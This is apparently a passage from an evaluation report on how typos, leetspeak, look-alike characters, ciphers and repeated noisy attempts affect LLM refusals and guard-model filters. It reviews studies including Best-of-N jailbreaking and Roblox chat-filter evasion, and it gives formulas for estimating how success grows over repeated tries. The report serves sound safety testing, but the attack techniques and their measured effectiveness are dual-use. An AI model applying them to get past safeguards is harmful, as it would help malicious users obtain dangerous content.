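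Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could change how they treat a misspelled request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of the open model Qwen3 with this reasoning on and off. The share of unsafe final answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on, a statistically significant increase for the three smaller sizes. Turning reasoning on had about as much effect as misspelling had on most of the 2024 models. Testers should therefore use the same reasoning mode for the clean and noisy requests, preferably the one the product's users will have.

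### Light and heavy typing errors

David and colleagues controlled the errors more closely. They sent 50 harmful requests from HarmBench to three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model received every request in clean, lightly damaged and heavily damaged versions. The light version imitated hurried typing with up to five slips, such as a neighbouring-key error, a misplaced capital or a full stop in place of a question mark, and changed about three characters per message on average. The heavy version had a neighbouring-key error in every second word, and the researchers describe it as a stress test rather than typical user noise.

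The models ran at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared their answers to the clean requests with their answers to the damaged ones. It refused to judge one request about biosecurity, which left 49 requests, or 294 clean–damaged pairs across the three models and two levels of damage.

Of those 294 pairs, 27 flipped (9.2%). In 15 pairs the model refused the clean request and answered the damaged one, and in the other 12 it did the opposite. The net change was 3 pairs in 294, or about 1 percentage point toward compliance. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about −2 to +4 points. The true uncertainty is larger because each of the 49 requests appears six times.

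David and colleagues write that flips toward compliance were concentrated in the heavy-typo condition, and give rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. With 49 requests per model, those rates correspond to 10, 8 and 4 flips, or 22 in total. But only 15 flips in the whole test were toward compliance, so the percentages must also include flips toward refusal. The 20% for Llama therefore doesn't measure how often heavy typos got it to answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

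If that reading is correct, about 5 of the 147 lightly damaged pairs flipped (3%), compared with 22 of the 147 heavily damaged pairs (15%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so heavier damage seems to cause more flips. It is less clear whether heavier damage also makes the models more permissive. Even if all 15 flips toward compliance came from the heavy condition, the split there would be 15 to 7, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

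Misunderstanding explains some of these flips, but probably not Llama's. The judge found that Llama misread only 1 of the 49 heavily damaged harmful requests, yet its outcome flipped on 10. Qwen misread 4 and flipped on 4, while Gemma misread 7 and flipped on 8.

Whether a response counts as a flip also depends on how the judge treats a partial answer. In a separate example, David and colleagues asked Llama how to break into the Pentagon. It refused the clean request in one short sentence. When every second word was damaged, it still said that it could not assist, but then described the building's security measures in general terms. They call this a bypass of the model's safety training. A tester who required substantial help with the break-in might label it a refusal.

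The test was too small to detect a slight weakening of refusal. At the observed flip rate of 9.2%, a test would need about 7,000 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a net change of 1 percentage point, and about 300 to have the same chance of detecting a change of 5 points. The result makes a large average effect unlikely for these models, but it can't rule out a small one, or a larger one in a single model.

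### Flips without spelling errors

*Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) also reports changes in both directions, from safe to unsafe responses and from unsafe to safe. The researchers altered harmful requests in realistic ways and sent them to several open models. They highlight unsafe responses that became refusals, and conclude that safety training is fragile and depends on context. Their abstract discusses typos and paraphrases together, so it doesn't show how many of the changes came from spelling.

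Heverin's exploratory study offers only limited evidence about typos, because none of its alterations was a misspelling. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused about 95% of the altered requests but answered at least one version of roughly 30% of the originals. Heverin altered the requests by giving the model a role, asking for more or less detail, adding restrictions, making the request hypothetical, or asking for a more abstract description. Some of these alterations also change what the user is asking for. A model might reasonably treat a request for a general description of a harmful program differently from a request for the program itself.

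The study still helps explain why altering a request sometimes gets it answered. All 71 of GPT-4o's answers came from 18 of the 65 original requests (28%), and it still refused most versions of those 18. If every altered version had had the same 4.4% chance of getting an answer, about 67% of the requests would have been answered at least once in 25 tries. The 18 requests seem to have been close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, while GPT-4o refused every version of the other 47.

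Whether the models helped depended much more on the kind of material requested than on the kind of alteration. GPT-4o gave at least some help with 16% of the altered requests for the text of a ransomware note, and GPT-4.1 with 24%, but neither helped with any of the altered requests for malware code. The association between the type of alteration and the outcome was weak, below 0.09 for both models on a scale from 0 to 1.

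Some of Heverin's flips may not be due to the wording. In Larsen's test of smaller models, 18% to 28% of clean harmful requests received both refusals and answers over 20 runs, though some runs used high temperatures.

### Typos and ordinary ability

Typos reduce performance on ordinary tasks more consistently than they weaken refusal. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested models on text with keyboard errors in several languages. The errors consistently lowered performance, most of all when the model had to write a longer answer or reason through a problem. Performance fell less on natural language inference, a task in which models decide whether one statement follows from another. Models were also generally more robust in languages with plenty of training text, and typos harmed translation from English less than translation into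 English.

The same study found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved results on clean text but may have made models more brittle on noisy text. Developers often teach refusal at around the same stage, so refusals could be brittle for a similar reason. The evidence for this is indirect, since the finding concerns performance on ordinary tasks.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) gives an example in which two typos, "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has", set off a chain of mistakes in a model's reasoning. The study is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary typing errors, though, because it used an algorithm to pick damaging typos, while people mistype without knowing which errors will do the most damage. The algorithm found the tokens that most affected the model's output, tried many typos in them, and kept the most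 damaging version for the next round.

Misspellings may affect refusal less than reasoning because refusal needs less information. A model can often tell from a few readable words that a request concerns a weapon or a scam, but it may need every number and name to be correct to solve a problem. This would fit the relatively good results for natural language inference, which also requires a decision rather than a long answer, but the studies here did not test the idea directly.

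If noise reduces the quality of answers, a harmful request that gets through because of its typos may also receive less useful help. Results from David and colleagues hint at this. When they heavily damaged harmless requests, the answers differed in substance from those to the clean versions in 26% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model, though some may not have been worse. To measure how much misspelling helps a malicious user, testers would need to grade the accuracy of the harmful answers as well as count them.

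### Why requests flip

The evidence best fits the idea that some requests are close to a model's boundary between refusing and complying, and that almost any change to the text can push them across it. This would explain why flips go in both directions, why the flips in Heverin's study came from a minority of requests, and why correctly spelled rewordings can have as large an effect as misspellings. It would also explain why heavier damage to the text causes more flips, since a larger change can move requests that started further from the boundary.

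Neither the 15-to-12 split nor the results for five of the eight models in SORRY-Bench show the strong lean toward compliance expected if refusal had weakened in general. Loss of meaning is not a good general explanation either, since Llama-3.1-8B flipped on many requests it had apparently understood.

Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B are the main exceptions. Their increases were too large and too one-sided to come only from random changes in how the models handled borderline requests. Either gaps in safety training or a reliance on alarming words could explain them. The large effect of technical terms fits the second explanation, because a technical term can replace an alarming everyday word without any misspelling. But technical wording can also make a request seem more professional, so this effect does not show which explanation is right.

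If most of the flips come from borderline requests, misspellings should also make models refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The flip counts above cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often this happens.

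## Testing deliberate misspelling, leetspeak and repeated attempts

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can distort the spelling of a request far more than accidental typos would, and can try again after each refusal. Heavy distortion often fails because the model can no longer interpret the request. Repetition helps more reliably, since even a small chance of success per try adds up over many tries.

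### Understanding and refusal

A model helps with a disguised harmful request only if it understands the request and does not refuse it. The harmful compliance rate C is therefore

C = U × (1 − R)

where U is the share of requests that the model understands and R is the share of those understood requests that it refuses. Disguise can lower both. A fall in R raises compliance and a fall in U reduces it, so the result can go either way, as in this invented example.

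| Disguise | Understood (U) | Refused if understood (R) | Harmful compliance (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Light | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| Heavy | 40% | 70% | 12% |
| Very heavy | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

Refusal keeps weakening as the text is more heavily disguised, but compliance rises and then falls because the model understands less of it. A more capable model that could read all of the very heavily disguised text, but had the same weakened refusal, would comply with half of the requests.

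Xie and colleagues found both patterns when they encoded the 440 SORRY-Bench requests in four ways. ASCII writes each letter as a number, Morse uses dots and dashes, and the Caesar and Atbash ciphers replace each letter with another. Few people can read such text at sight, so these codes go beyond what this report calls noise, but they show how models respond in an extreme case. The table gives harmful compliance rates for four of the eight models.

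| Model | Plain | ASCII | Caesar | Morse | Atbash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 42% | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The other four models also answered at most 5% of the requests in any code. Most models could not understand the codes, so the low rates are not a sign of caution.

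GPT-4o's compliance rose by 12 percentage points with ASCII and 16 with Caesar. It must have understood at least 46% of the Caesar requests, because it gave real help with that many. It must also have refused less often, because it refused about 70% of the plain requests but at most 54% of the Caesar requests, even if it understood all of them. GPT-4o gave no help with the Atbash requests, but this doesn't show whether it would have refused them if it had understood them.

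A disguise that fails against a weak model may work against a stronger one, unless the stronger model refuses harmful requests in every kind of text it can read.

### Leetspeak and look-alike characters

Published results for leetspeak and look-alike characters range from almost no harmful answers to more than half, mainly because researchers counted different things. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) and *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested small and medium-sized open models and labelled misunderstandings separately. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) tested three commercial models and scored each answer by how much harmful information it contained. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) judged whether attempts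 succeeded mostly by keyword rules.

| Test and measure | Models | Requests | Judge | Change to the text | Plain | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Safi, on-topic answers | 10 open models | 200 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Leetspeak | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Maddula, harmful compliance | 5 open models | 300 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Leetspeak and emoji | 22.9% | 2.4% |
| Maddula, harmful compliance | 5 open models | 300 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Look-alike characters and emoji | 22.9% | 16.9% |
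| Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, severity score | GPT-5 | 81 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Leetspeak | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, severity score | Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Leetspeak | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, severity score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Leetspeak | 21.4% | 14.8% |
| Sarabamoun, success rate | 7 open models | 10 | Keyword rules, some human checks | Look-alike characters | no baseline | 58.7% |
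| Sarabamoun, success rate | 7 open models | 10 | Keyword rules, some human checks | Reordered characters | no baseline | 64.9% |

In every comparison with a plain baseline, the altered text scored lower. Bin Safi's results fit this pattern, even though the ten models refused 98.0% of the plain English requests and only 47.8% of the leetspeak versions. Another 51.8% of the leetspeak replies were off-topic, so about 8 of the 2,000 were on-topic answers, compared with about 40 for plain English. If Bin Safi had counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance, the compliance rate for leetspeak would have been 52% instead of 0.4%.

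The models varied greatly in how often they refused requests written in leetspeak. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B refused 16%, while Gemma-2-9B refused 89%. Model size did not reliably predict refusal, since Llama-3.2-3B refused 88% and Gemma-3-27B, nine times larger, refused 78%.

Bin Safi also tested whether the models could work out what a rewritten request meant. The models chose its meaning from four similar options, and Bin Safi measured the probability of each answer letter, so the models could not refuse. The test covered leetspeak and two ways of writing Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters. Twelve combinations of model and writing style passed a check that the model could handle the question format. In all twelve, the model identified the meaning more often than it responded to the request itself with a refusal or an on-topic answer. The gap ranged from 22 to 80.5 percentage points.

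In the formula, U has to measure what a model understands while it is responding. A model can score much higher when asked to interpret the text, and using that score would then greatly overstate the harmful compliance to expect. When Bin Safi told models to decode a request first and then answer their own decoded version, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations. Models seem to refuse fairly normally once they have the plain text in front of them. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might decode the request without being told to, so results from models without such reasoning may not apply to it.

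### Where the lost answers went

Maddula compared how five models answered each request when it was written plainly and when it was written in leetspeak with emoji. The plain versions produced 343 harmful answers in 1,500 attempts. With leetspeak and emoji, 242 of those 343 answers became misunderstandings, 67 became safe responses, 26 were still harmful and 8 were impossible to classify. The other 1,157 attempts produced only 10 new harmful answers. In one misunderstanding, Mistral 7B read a leetspeak version of "step-by-step" as the width and height of an image.

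Misunderstandings rose from 0.3% to 36.5% overall. The true increase may be smaller, because the automatic judge labelled replies to leetspeak as misunderstandings more often than the human checker did. The averages also reflect Mistral 7B more than the group, because it complied with 91% of the plain requests and so produced about 273 of the 343 harmful answers. The other four models together complied with about 6%, so leetspeak could not have reduced their compliance by much.

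Look-alike characters caused far fewer misunderstandings (6.3%). With them, 136 harmful answers disappeared and 46 new ones appeared. Maddula sent each version once, at the models' default settings, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The look-alike versions also contained emoji that the plain ones did not, so the characters alone may not explain the 6-point fall in harmful compliance.

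Llama 3.1 8B wrote some Cyrillic in its replies to 23 of the 300 look-alike requests, and Llama 3.2 3B sometimes began a refusal in Cyrillic before returning to English. A search for English refusal phrases could miss such a refusal and record it as compliance.

That kind of mistake could help explain Sarabamoun's much higher success rates. If the keyword rules counted off-topic or foreign-language replies as successes, many of the successes were misunderstandings or refusals. The lack of a baseline with undisguised requests is an even bigger problem. Mistral 7B's 92% success rate across several kinds of look-alike text may not be due to the disguise, because Maddula measured almost the same rate for a Mistral 7B model with no disguise. With only ten base requests, a few unusually easy ones could also have raised all the rates. The results are better evidence that models differ, since GPT-OSS-20B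 had a rate of only 10% on the same look-alike text.

### Commercial models

The commercial models in Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's test date from 2025 and are far more capable than the small open models above. The researchers scored a full refusal as 0, a partial leak of harmful information as one third, an answer with most of the requested information as two thirds, and full compliance as 1. They then averaged the scores over the 81 requests.

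The differences for leetspeak were small. GPT-5's fall of 0.8 points amounts to two answers moving down by one level, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall of 6.6 points amounts to about five answers changing from full compliance to full refusal. Of the three differences, only this one suggests a real effect, and even that is uncertain with 81 requests.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju concluded that the models recognised character tricks as attempts to evade their safeguards and refused more firmly. That is plausible, but they had no separate label for misunderstandings, so reduced understanding could also explain the lower scores. They gave their judge the category of harm but not the original request, which made it hard to tell whether an answer addressed that request.

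In the same test, replacing the alarming words with correctly spelled euphemisms raised the scores to 16.5% for GPT-5, 15.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 34.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording weakened refusal more than misspelling did, as in SORRY-Bench, where the rewordings used technical terms.

If models treat strange characters as suspicious, they may also refuse harmless messages that contain them. Neither Maddula nor Dhahbi and Thimmaraju included harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) included them in a test of look-alike characters on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that refusal mostly no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. A high refusal rate for disguised harmful requests therefore does not by itself show that a model has recognised the harm. That study placed the altered text in a template that labelled it as encoded, so the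 effect could be weaker for messages that simply contain look-alike characters.

### How useful the answers were

Leetspeak got almost nothing useful to a malicious sender from small open models. Bin Safi had another model check every on-topic answer for specific, usable harmful content. It found some in 116 of 548 such answers across plain and rewritten text in all the languages. Many of the rest were harmless, such as general safety warnings. Only about 8 of the 2,000 replies to leetspeak were on topic, so at most 0.4% could have been useful. The answers stopped after 96 tokens, which might have cut off some harmful content, but allowing 256 tokens did not raise the rate above 4.0% for any model and kind of rewriting that Bin Safi checked.

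Commercial models rarely answer, but their answers may be more useful when they do. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju classed only 16% to 30% of the non-refusals as partial leaks, both for plain requests and for a group of disguises that included leetspeak. In the rest, the model gave most or all of the information. There were few such answers, and the researchers did not publish a separate breakdown for leetspeak.

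GPT-4o's answers to the coded SORRY-Bench requests counted as compliance only if they contained substantial help. This suggests that a disguise does not necessarily make the answer worse if the model is capable enough to decode it. A tester could check this by taking requests that the model answers in both plain and disguised form and comparing the accuracy of the two answers.

### Why an average over single tries is too low

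Most of the rates above are for a single attempt at each request. A persistent sender needs only one useful answer, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

Suppose a tester sends M differently misspelled versions of one request, stores the answers, and finds that k of them give real help. The estimated chance that a sender gets at least one such answer in N tries is

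1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (This C is unrelated to the compliance rate above.) The fraction is the chance that N answers drawn at random from the stored ones include none of the k successes. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, used this fraction to estimate how often a model's refusals survive repeated attempts.

With M = 100, k = 2 and N = 25, the draw leaves out one success with probability 75/100 and, if it does, leaves out the other with probability 74/99. The chance of missing both is 0.75 × 0.747 = 0.56, so the chance of at least one success is about 44%, compared with 2% for a single try. The estimate for the same request is 19% for 10 tries and 75% for 50.

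A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁵, gives 40%. This method tends to give too low a figure because it treats 2% as the exact success rate, when 2% is only an estimate from 100 tries. The formula with stored answers avoids this bias as long as N is no larger than M, but it becomes unreliable when N is close to M. At N = 100 it must give 100%, because drawing every stored answer always includes the two successes. Storing several times as many answers as the largest N of interest gives a steadier estimate.

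The tester then repeats the calculation for each request and averages the results. Pooling all the tries first would give the wrong answer, because a model may comply with some requests more often than others. Two models might each comply with 2% of single tries over 100 requests. If one helps with 2% of the versions of every request, a sender with 25 tries succeeds on about 44% of the requests. If the other always answers two of the requests and never answers the remaining 98, 25 tries still succeed on only 2%. Real models fall between these extremes. In Heverin's test, GPT-4o's answers came from a minority of the requests, which made repeated tries less effective than the single-try average would suggest.

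A request that never succeeds in 100 tries has an estimated success rate of zero for every N, but that does not prove it is safe. If the true rate were 3% per try, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 100 tries, yet a sender with 25 tries would succeed more than half the time. Judge errors can also make the estimated success rate too high, because false alarms add up over repeated tries.

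The formula also assumes that each try is independent of the earlier ones. A sender who adjusts the wording in response to refusals may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A service that suspends accounts for repeated harmful requests may stop the sender sooner.

### Twenty-five random variants

Vega and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated tries. They made 25 random variants of each of 450 SORRY-Bench requests at a noise strength of 0.05 and sent them to 17 models, including GPT-4o. Some variants had random character edits throughout, and others had a single string of random characters inserted before, after or inside the request. The researchers used a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model to judge the answers.

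At temperature 0, the variants increased the share of requests answered by safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points. Increases were similar for models without explicit safety training, such as Mistral and Vicuna. Character edits usually had a larger effect than inserted strings, sometimes at least twice as large.

To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a request with character edits as answered only if the judge flagged at least two or three of its 25 answers, depending on the type of edit. The table shows the effect of this threshold on the results for GPT-4o, which answered 34.9% of the plain requests when they tested it in November 2024.

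| Random change to the request | Increase, at least one flagged answer | Increase, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced characters | 14.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Inserted characters | 8.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Deleted characters | 14.2 points | 9.3 points |
| String added at the end | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| String added at the start | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |

The threshold stayed at one flagged answer for strings added at the start or end, because human checks showed that this was the best criterion. For replaced characters, the stricter threshold removed almost two-thirds of the apparent increase. It would also have removed some real successes, since someone making 25 attempts needs only one harmful answer. The true increase therefore probably lies between the figures in the two columns.

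Vega and colleagues suggest that character edits are more effective than inserted strings because they change how the tokenizer splits the whole request, while an inserted string leaves most of the original tokens intact. In support of this, raising the noise strength from 0.05 to 0.1 tended to increase the effect of character edits but made little difference for inserted strings. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, this amount of noise apparently weakened refusal more than it damaged understanding, at least for a sender with 25 tries.

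A system prompt that told the models to be safe lowered their compliance with unedited requests but did not remove the effect of the noise. Even with this prompt, character edits raised the compliance rate by an average of about 4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 21 for Phi 3 Small. Larger models tended to be safer, though Phi 3 Medium was less safe than the smaller Phi models.

Compressing a model can also change the result. Storing each weight in 4 bits, which lets a model run on cheaper hardware, made several models noticeably less safe, while 8-bit compression changed the rates by at most 5 points. Testers should therefore test the compressed version if users will have it.

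### Noise compared with plain repetition

The increases at temperature 0 combine the effects of misspelling and repetition. At this setting, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the plain request, so the sender effectively has one plain try but 25 different noisy ones. A fair comparison also requires sending the plain request 25 times at a temperature where the answers vary.

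Vega and colleagues compared repeating a plain request with repeating it with random noise added, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Repeating the plain request alone raised the success rate, and adding noise generally lowered it again. Deleting characters still raised it somewhat further for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. For most of the models, then, misspelling a request added little or nothing when repeating it already produced varied answers.

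The best-known earlier result points the other way. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues scrambled letters, randomized capitals and changed characters in 159 requests. Within 10,000 tries, they got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 500 tries each at temperature 1, the noisy requests succeeded 22 times as often as repeated plain ones on GPT-4o, and 3.5 times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

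The number of tries may explain part of the disagreement, since unusual variants have more chances to succeed in 500 tries than in 25. The requests also differed. GPT-4o answered about a third of Vega and colleagues' requests on the first plain try, but only about 2.5% of Hughes and colleagues' requests in 500 plain tries. Noise may help more with requests that a model almost always refuses, because repeating them unchanged rarely works. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

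Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand and found that most of the successes were detailed and clearly harmful. But when they sent a successful variant again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so a tester who reports a single success should also report how often the same variant works when sent again.

### Predicting larger numbers of tries

Testing 10,000 variants of every request is expensive, so Hughes and colleagues tried to predict the result from fewer. They fitted a power law, −log(S) = aN⁻ᵇ, where S is the share of requests answered within N tries and a and b are constants for each model. When S is close to 1, the left side is approximately the share of requests still unanswered, so every tenfold increase in tries divides that share by about the same factor. Extrapolating from 1,000 tries to several thousand or 10,000 gave predictions that were off by about 4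 to 5 percentage points on average, but were too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that needs less data. It assumes that the success rate per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Using 100 samples, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. It also leads to a power law when the number of tries is large.

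Biroli disputes that a fixed power law exists. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the share of unanswered requests fell faster and faster as the number of tries grew. The rate of decline at two tries was equivalent to dividing that share by about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in tries, compared with more than 100 at several hundred tries. Biroli instead uses a distribution of difficulty with fewer extremely resistant requests. When extended from 100 tries to 10,000 on two Qwen models, this method predicted the unanswered share to within a factor of about 1.2, while the beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

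Halder and colleagues had also reported that the decline eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once the model has answered every request except the hardest one, the rest of the curve depends only on that request, so that part of the curve reveals little about the model in general.

Biroli's evidence applies only indirectly to misspelling, because most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model instead of changing the spelling. A smaller check used misspelled text with one model and 100 requests. The general form of the theory also held in that check, but the check used at most 100 variants per request, so it did not test the prediction for 10,000 misspellings.

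The judges also disagreed strongly. One flagged 4.4% of the answers, and people agreed with only 14% of its flags. Another flagged 0.3%, and people agreed with 79% of its flags. Biroli's extrapolations worked with either judge's labels, but the predicted level of risk depended heavily on the judge.

The formula based on stored answers avoids the dispute because it makes no assumption about how difficulty varies between requests, but it cannot estimate the success rate for more tries than the tester has stored. A tester who wants to know what 100 tries would achieve should collect several hundred per request instead of extrapolating from 25. The published success rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cannot replace new measurements, because both models date from 2024 and newer models differ in how well they read disguised text and how they learned to refuse.

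## Testing the filters and monitors around the model

A filter is usually smaller than the model it protects, so it can miss a misspelled message that the model understands. It also compares each message's score with a fixed threshold, so a misspelling that lowers the score slightly can let a borderline message through.

A test of the complete system can easily overlook a filter's weakness to misspellings. Suppose misspelling doubles the share of harmful messages that the filter misses, from 10% to 20%, and the model refuses 95% of those it receives. The share of harmful messages that get an answer rises only from 0.5% to 1%. In a test with 400 harmful requests, that is four answers instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the filter missed 80 messages instead of 40. The weakness may show up only when the developer installs a model that refuses less often.

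A tester should also send the clean and noisy messages straight to the filter and record its score for each one. The tester can then calculate the miss rate, which is the share of harmful messages that the filter passes, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Evaluating a filter is simpler than evaluating a model because the tester already knows which messages are harmful and doesn't need a judge to label answers.

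### Early tests of moderation filters

The first tests concerned abusive comments on websites. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues showed that typos could deceive Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) recounts that result and adds that the published examples worked less well after an update to Perspective. That is only weak evidence of a general improvement, since an update can fix known examples but not similar ones.

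*HateCheck* (2020) made such testing more systematic by grouping short sentences according to the ability they test. Five of the groups contain spelling changes such as swapped letters, added spaces and leetspeak. Two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, caught 44% and 38% of the hateful sentences with added spaces, and 48% and 44% of those in leetspeak. Perspective did much better on the spelling tests.

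However, the spelling groups contain no harmless sentences, and Perspective tended to flag too much. It correctly classified only 4% of the harmless sentences that negated a hateful statement, and 16% to 18% of those that argued against hate. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) found the same pattern in ChatGPT, a much more capable system. Depending on the language and the spelling change, ChatGPT caught 84% to 100% of the misspelled hateful sentences, but it correctly passed only 1% to 41% of sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. Some of the apparent skill with misspellings could come from flagging anything that resembles hate, and measuring how much would require tests with misspelled harmless sentences.

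Larger audits have not filled this gap. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, but varied the names of social groups and not the spelling. OpenAI's service missed between 9% and 53% of the hateful texts, depending on the dataset. Because these rates differ so much, a spelling effect measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

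### Evasion in Roblox chat

Kaushik and Hasan (2026) studied what people do after a filter blocks their messages, which tests with prepared sentences can't show. Their paper, *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examines a gaming platform with many child users. They recorded video of 336 hours of public chat in four games and used text-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had replaced part of 88,273 messages (4.3%) with hash signs.

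The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users, each with at least seven masked messages. When a message was blocked, these users often tried again in another form. Kaushik and Hasan describe six techniques, the most common of which was splitting a message over several lines. The others were rewording the message, altering the spelling, using leetspeak, using code words, and trying variants to see what the filter would allow. Altered spelling and leetspeak got through at least some of the time, even though Roblox's documentation describes a filter that uses AI to take context into account.

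The study does not show how often misspelling works. It gives no count for each technique, and the recordings show the chat only after filtering, so a failed misspelling appears as a row of hash signs. The 94 users were also far from typical. Some respellings may have been accidental, because many players are still learning to write and the text-recognition software sometimes misread letters. In a check against two hours of human transcription, the software recovered 92% of the messages, with an average similarity of 97% to the human version.

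Masking immediately shows the sender which words the filter blocked, which makes the next attempt to evade it easier. Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging whole conversations instead of single messages, and using a slower, more accurate model for users the filter has repeatedly flagged. A tester of such a system would have to send sequences of messages from the same account.

### Guard models on noisy text

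Many current filters are guard models, which are language models trained to label a message or an answer as safe or unsafe. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 900 Polish texts and on noisy copies with 1 to 20 changes each, including keyboard typos, missing accents and swapped letters. Each filter's score was the average of its F1 for unsafe texts and its F1 for safe texts, and a perfect filter would score 1. F1 for unsafe texts is 2T/(2T + A + M), where T is the number of unsafe texts caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses.

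| Filter | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1, with a list of harm categories | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, with translated examples added | 0.935 | 0.879 |

GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, lost the most performance on noisy text, and the small Polish model HerBERT lost the least. Evidently, a model that can read noisy text may still judge it differently from clean text, and a small filter can be robust. HerBERT had an advantage because its training examples came from the same collection as the test. Adding about 143,000 machine-translated examples raised its score on clean text but lowered its score on noisy text, so a developer who chose between the two versions by clean-text score would have picked the less robust one.

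Most of the Polish texts were answers written by models. A deployed output filter would rarely receive such answers with misspellings, so the results are better evidence of the filters' general sensitivity to noise than of their performance in use. The combined score also doesn't show whether the filters missed more harmful text or flagged more harmless text.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report the two errors separately for fifteen guard models, including their own company's. They altered Russian requests in eight ways, such as replacing characters, inserting symbols, capitalizing letters at random and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

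| Guard model | Misses, clean | Misses, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

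Misses rose for twelve of the fifteen models. They fell for the three Llama Guard models, but false alarms rose for all three. Llama Guard 4 seems to have flagged text simply because it was altered, and in a test with only harmful requests, the alterations would have appeared to make it safer.

The clean and altered sets contained different mixes of requests, which can make a combined score misleading. Qwen3Guard 4B's F1 score rose from 0.76 on clean requests to 0.88 on altered ones, even though its miss rate doubled and its false alarm rate stayed the same. About 43% of the altered requests were harmful, while the published rates imply that about 7% of the clean ones were. When harmful requests are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms for each correct detection, which lowers F1. The difference in mix could also explain part of the change in error rates.

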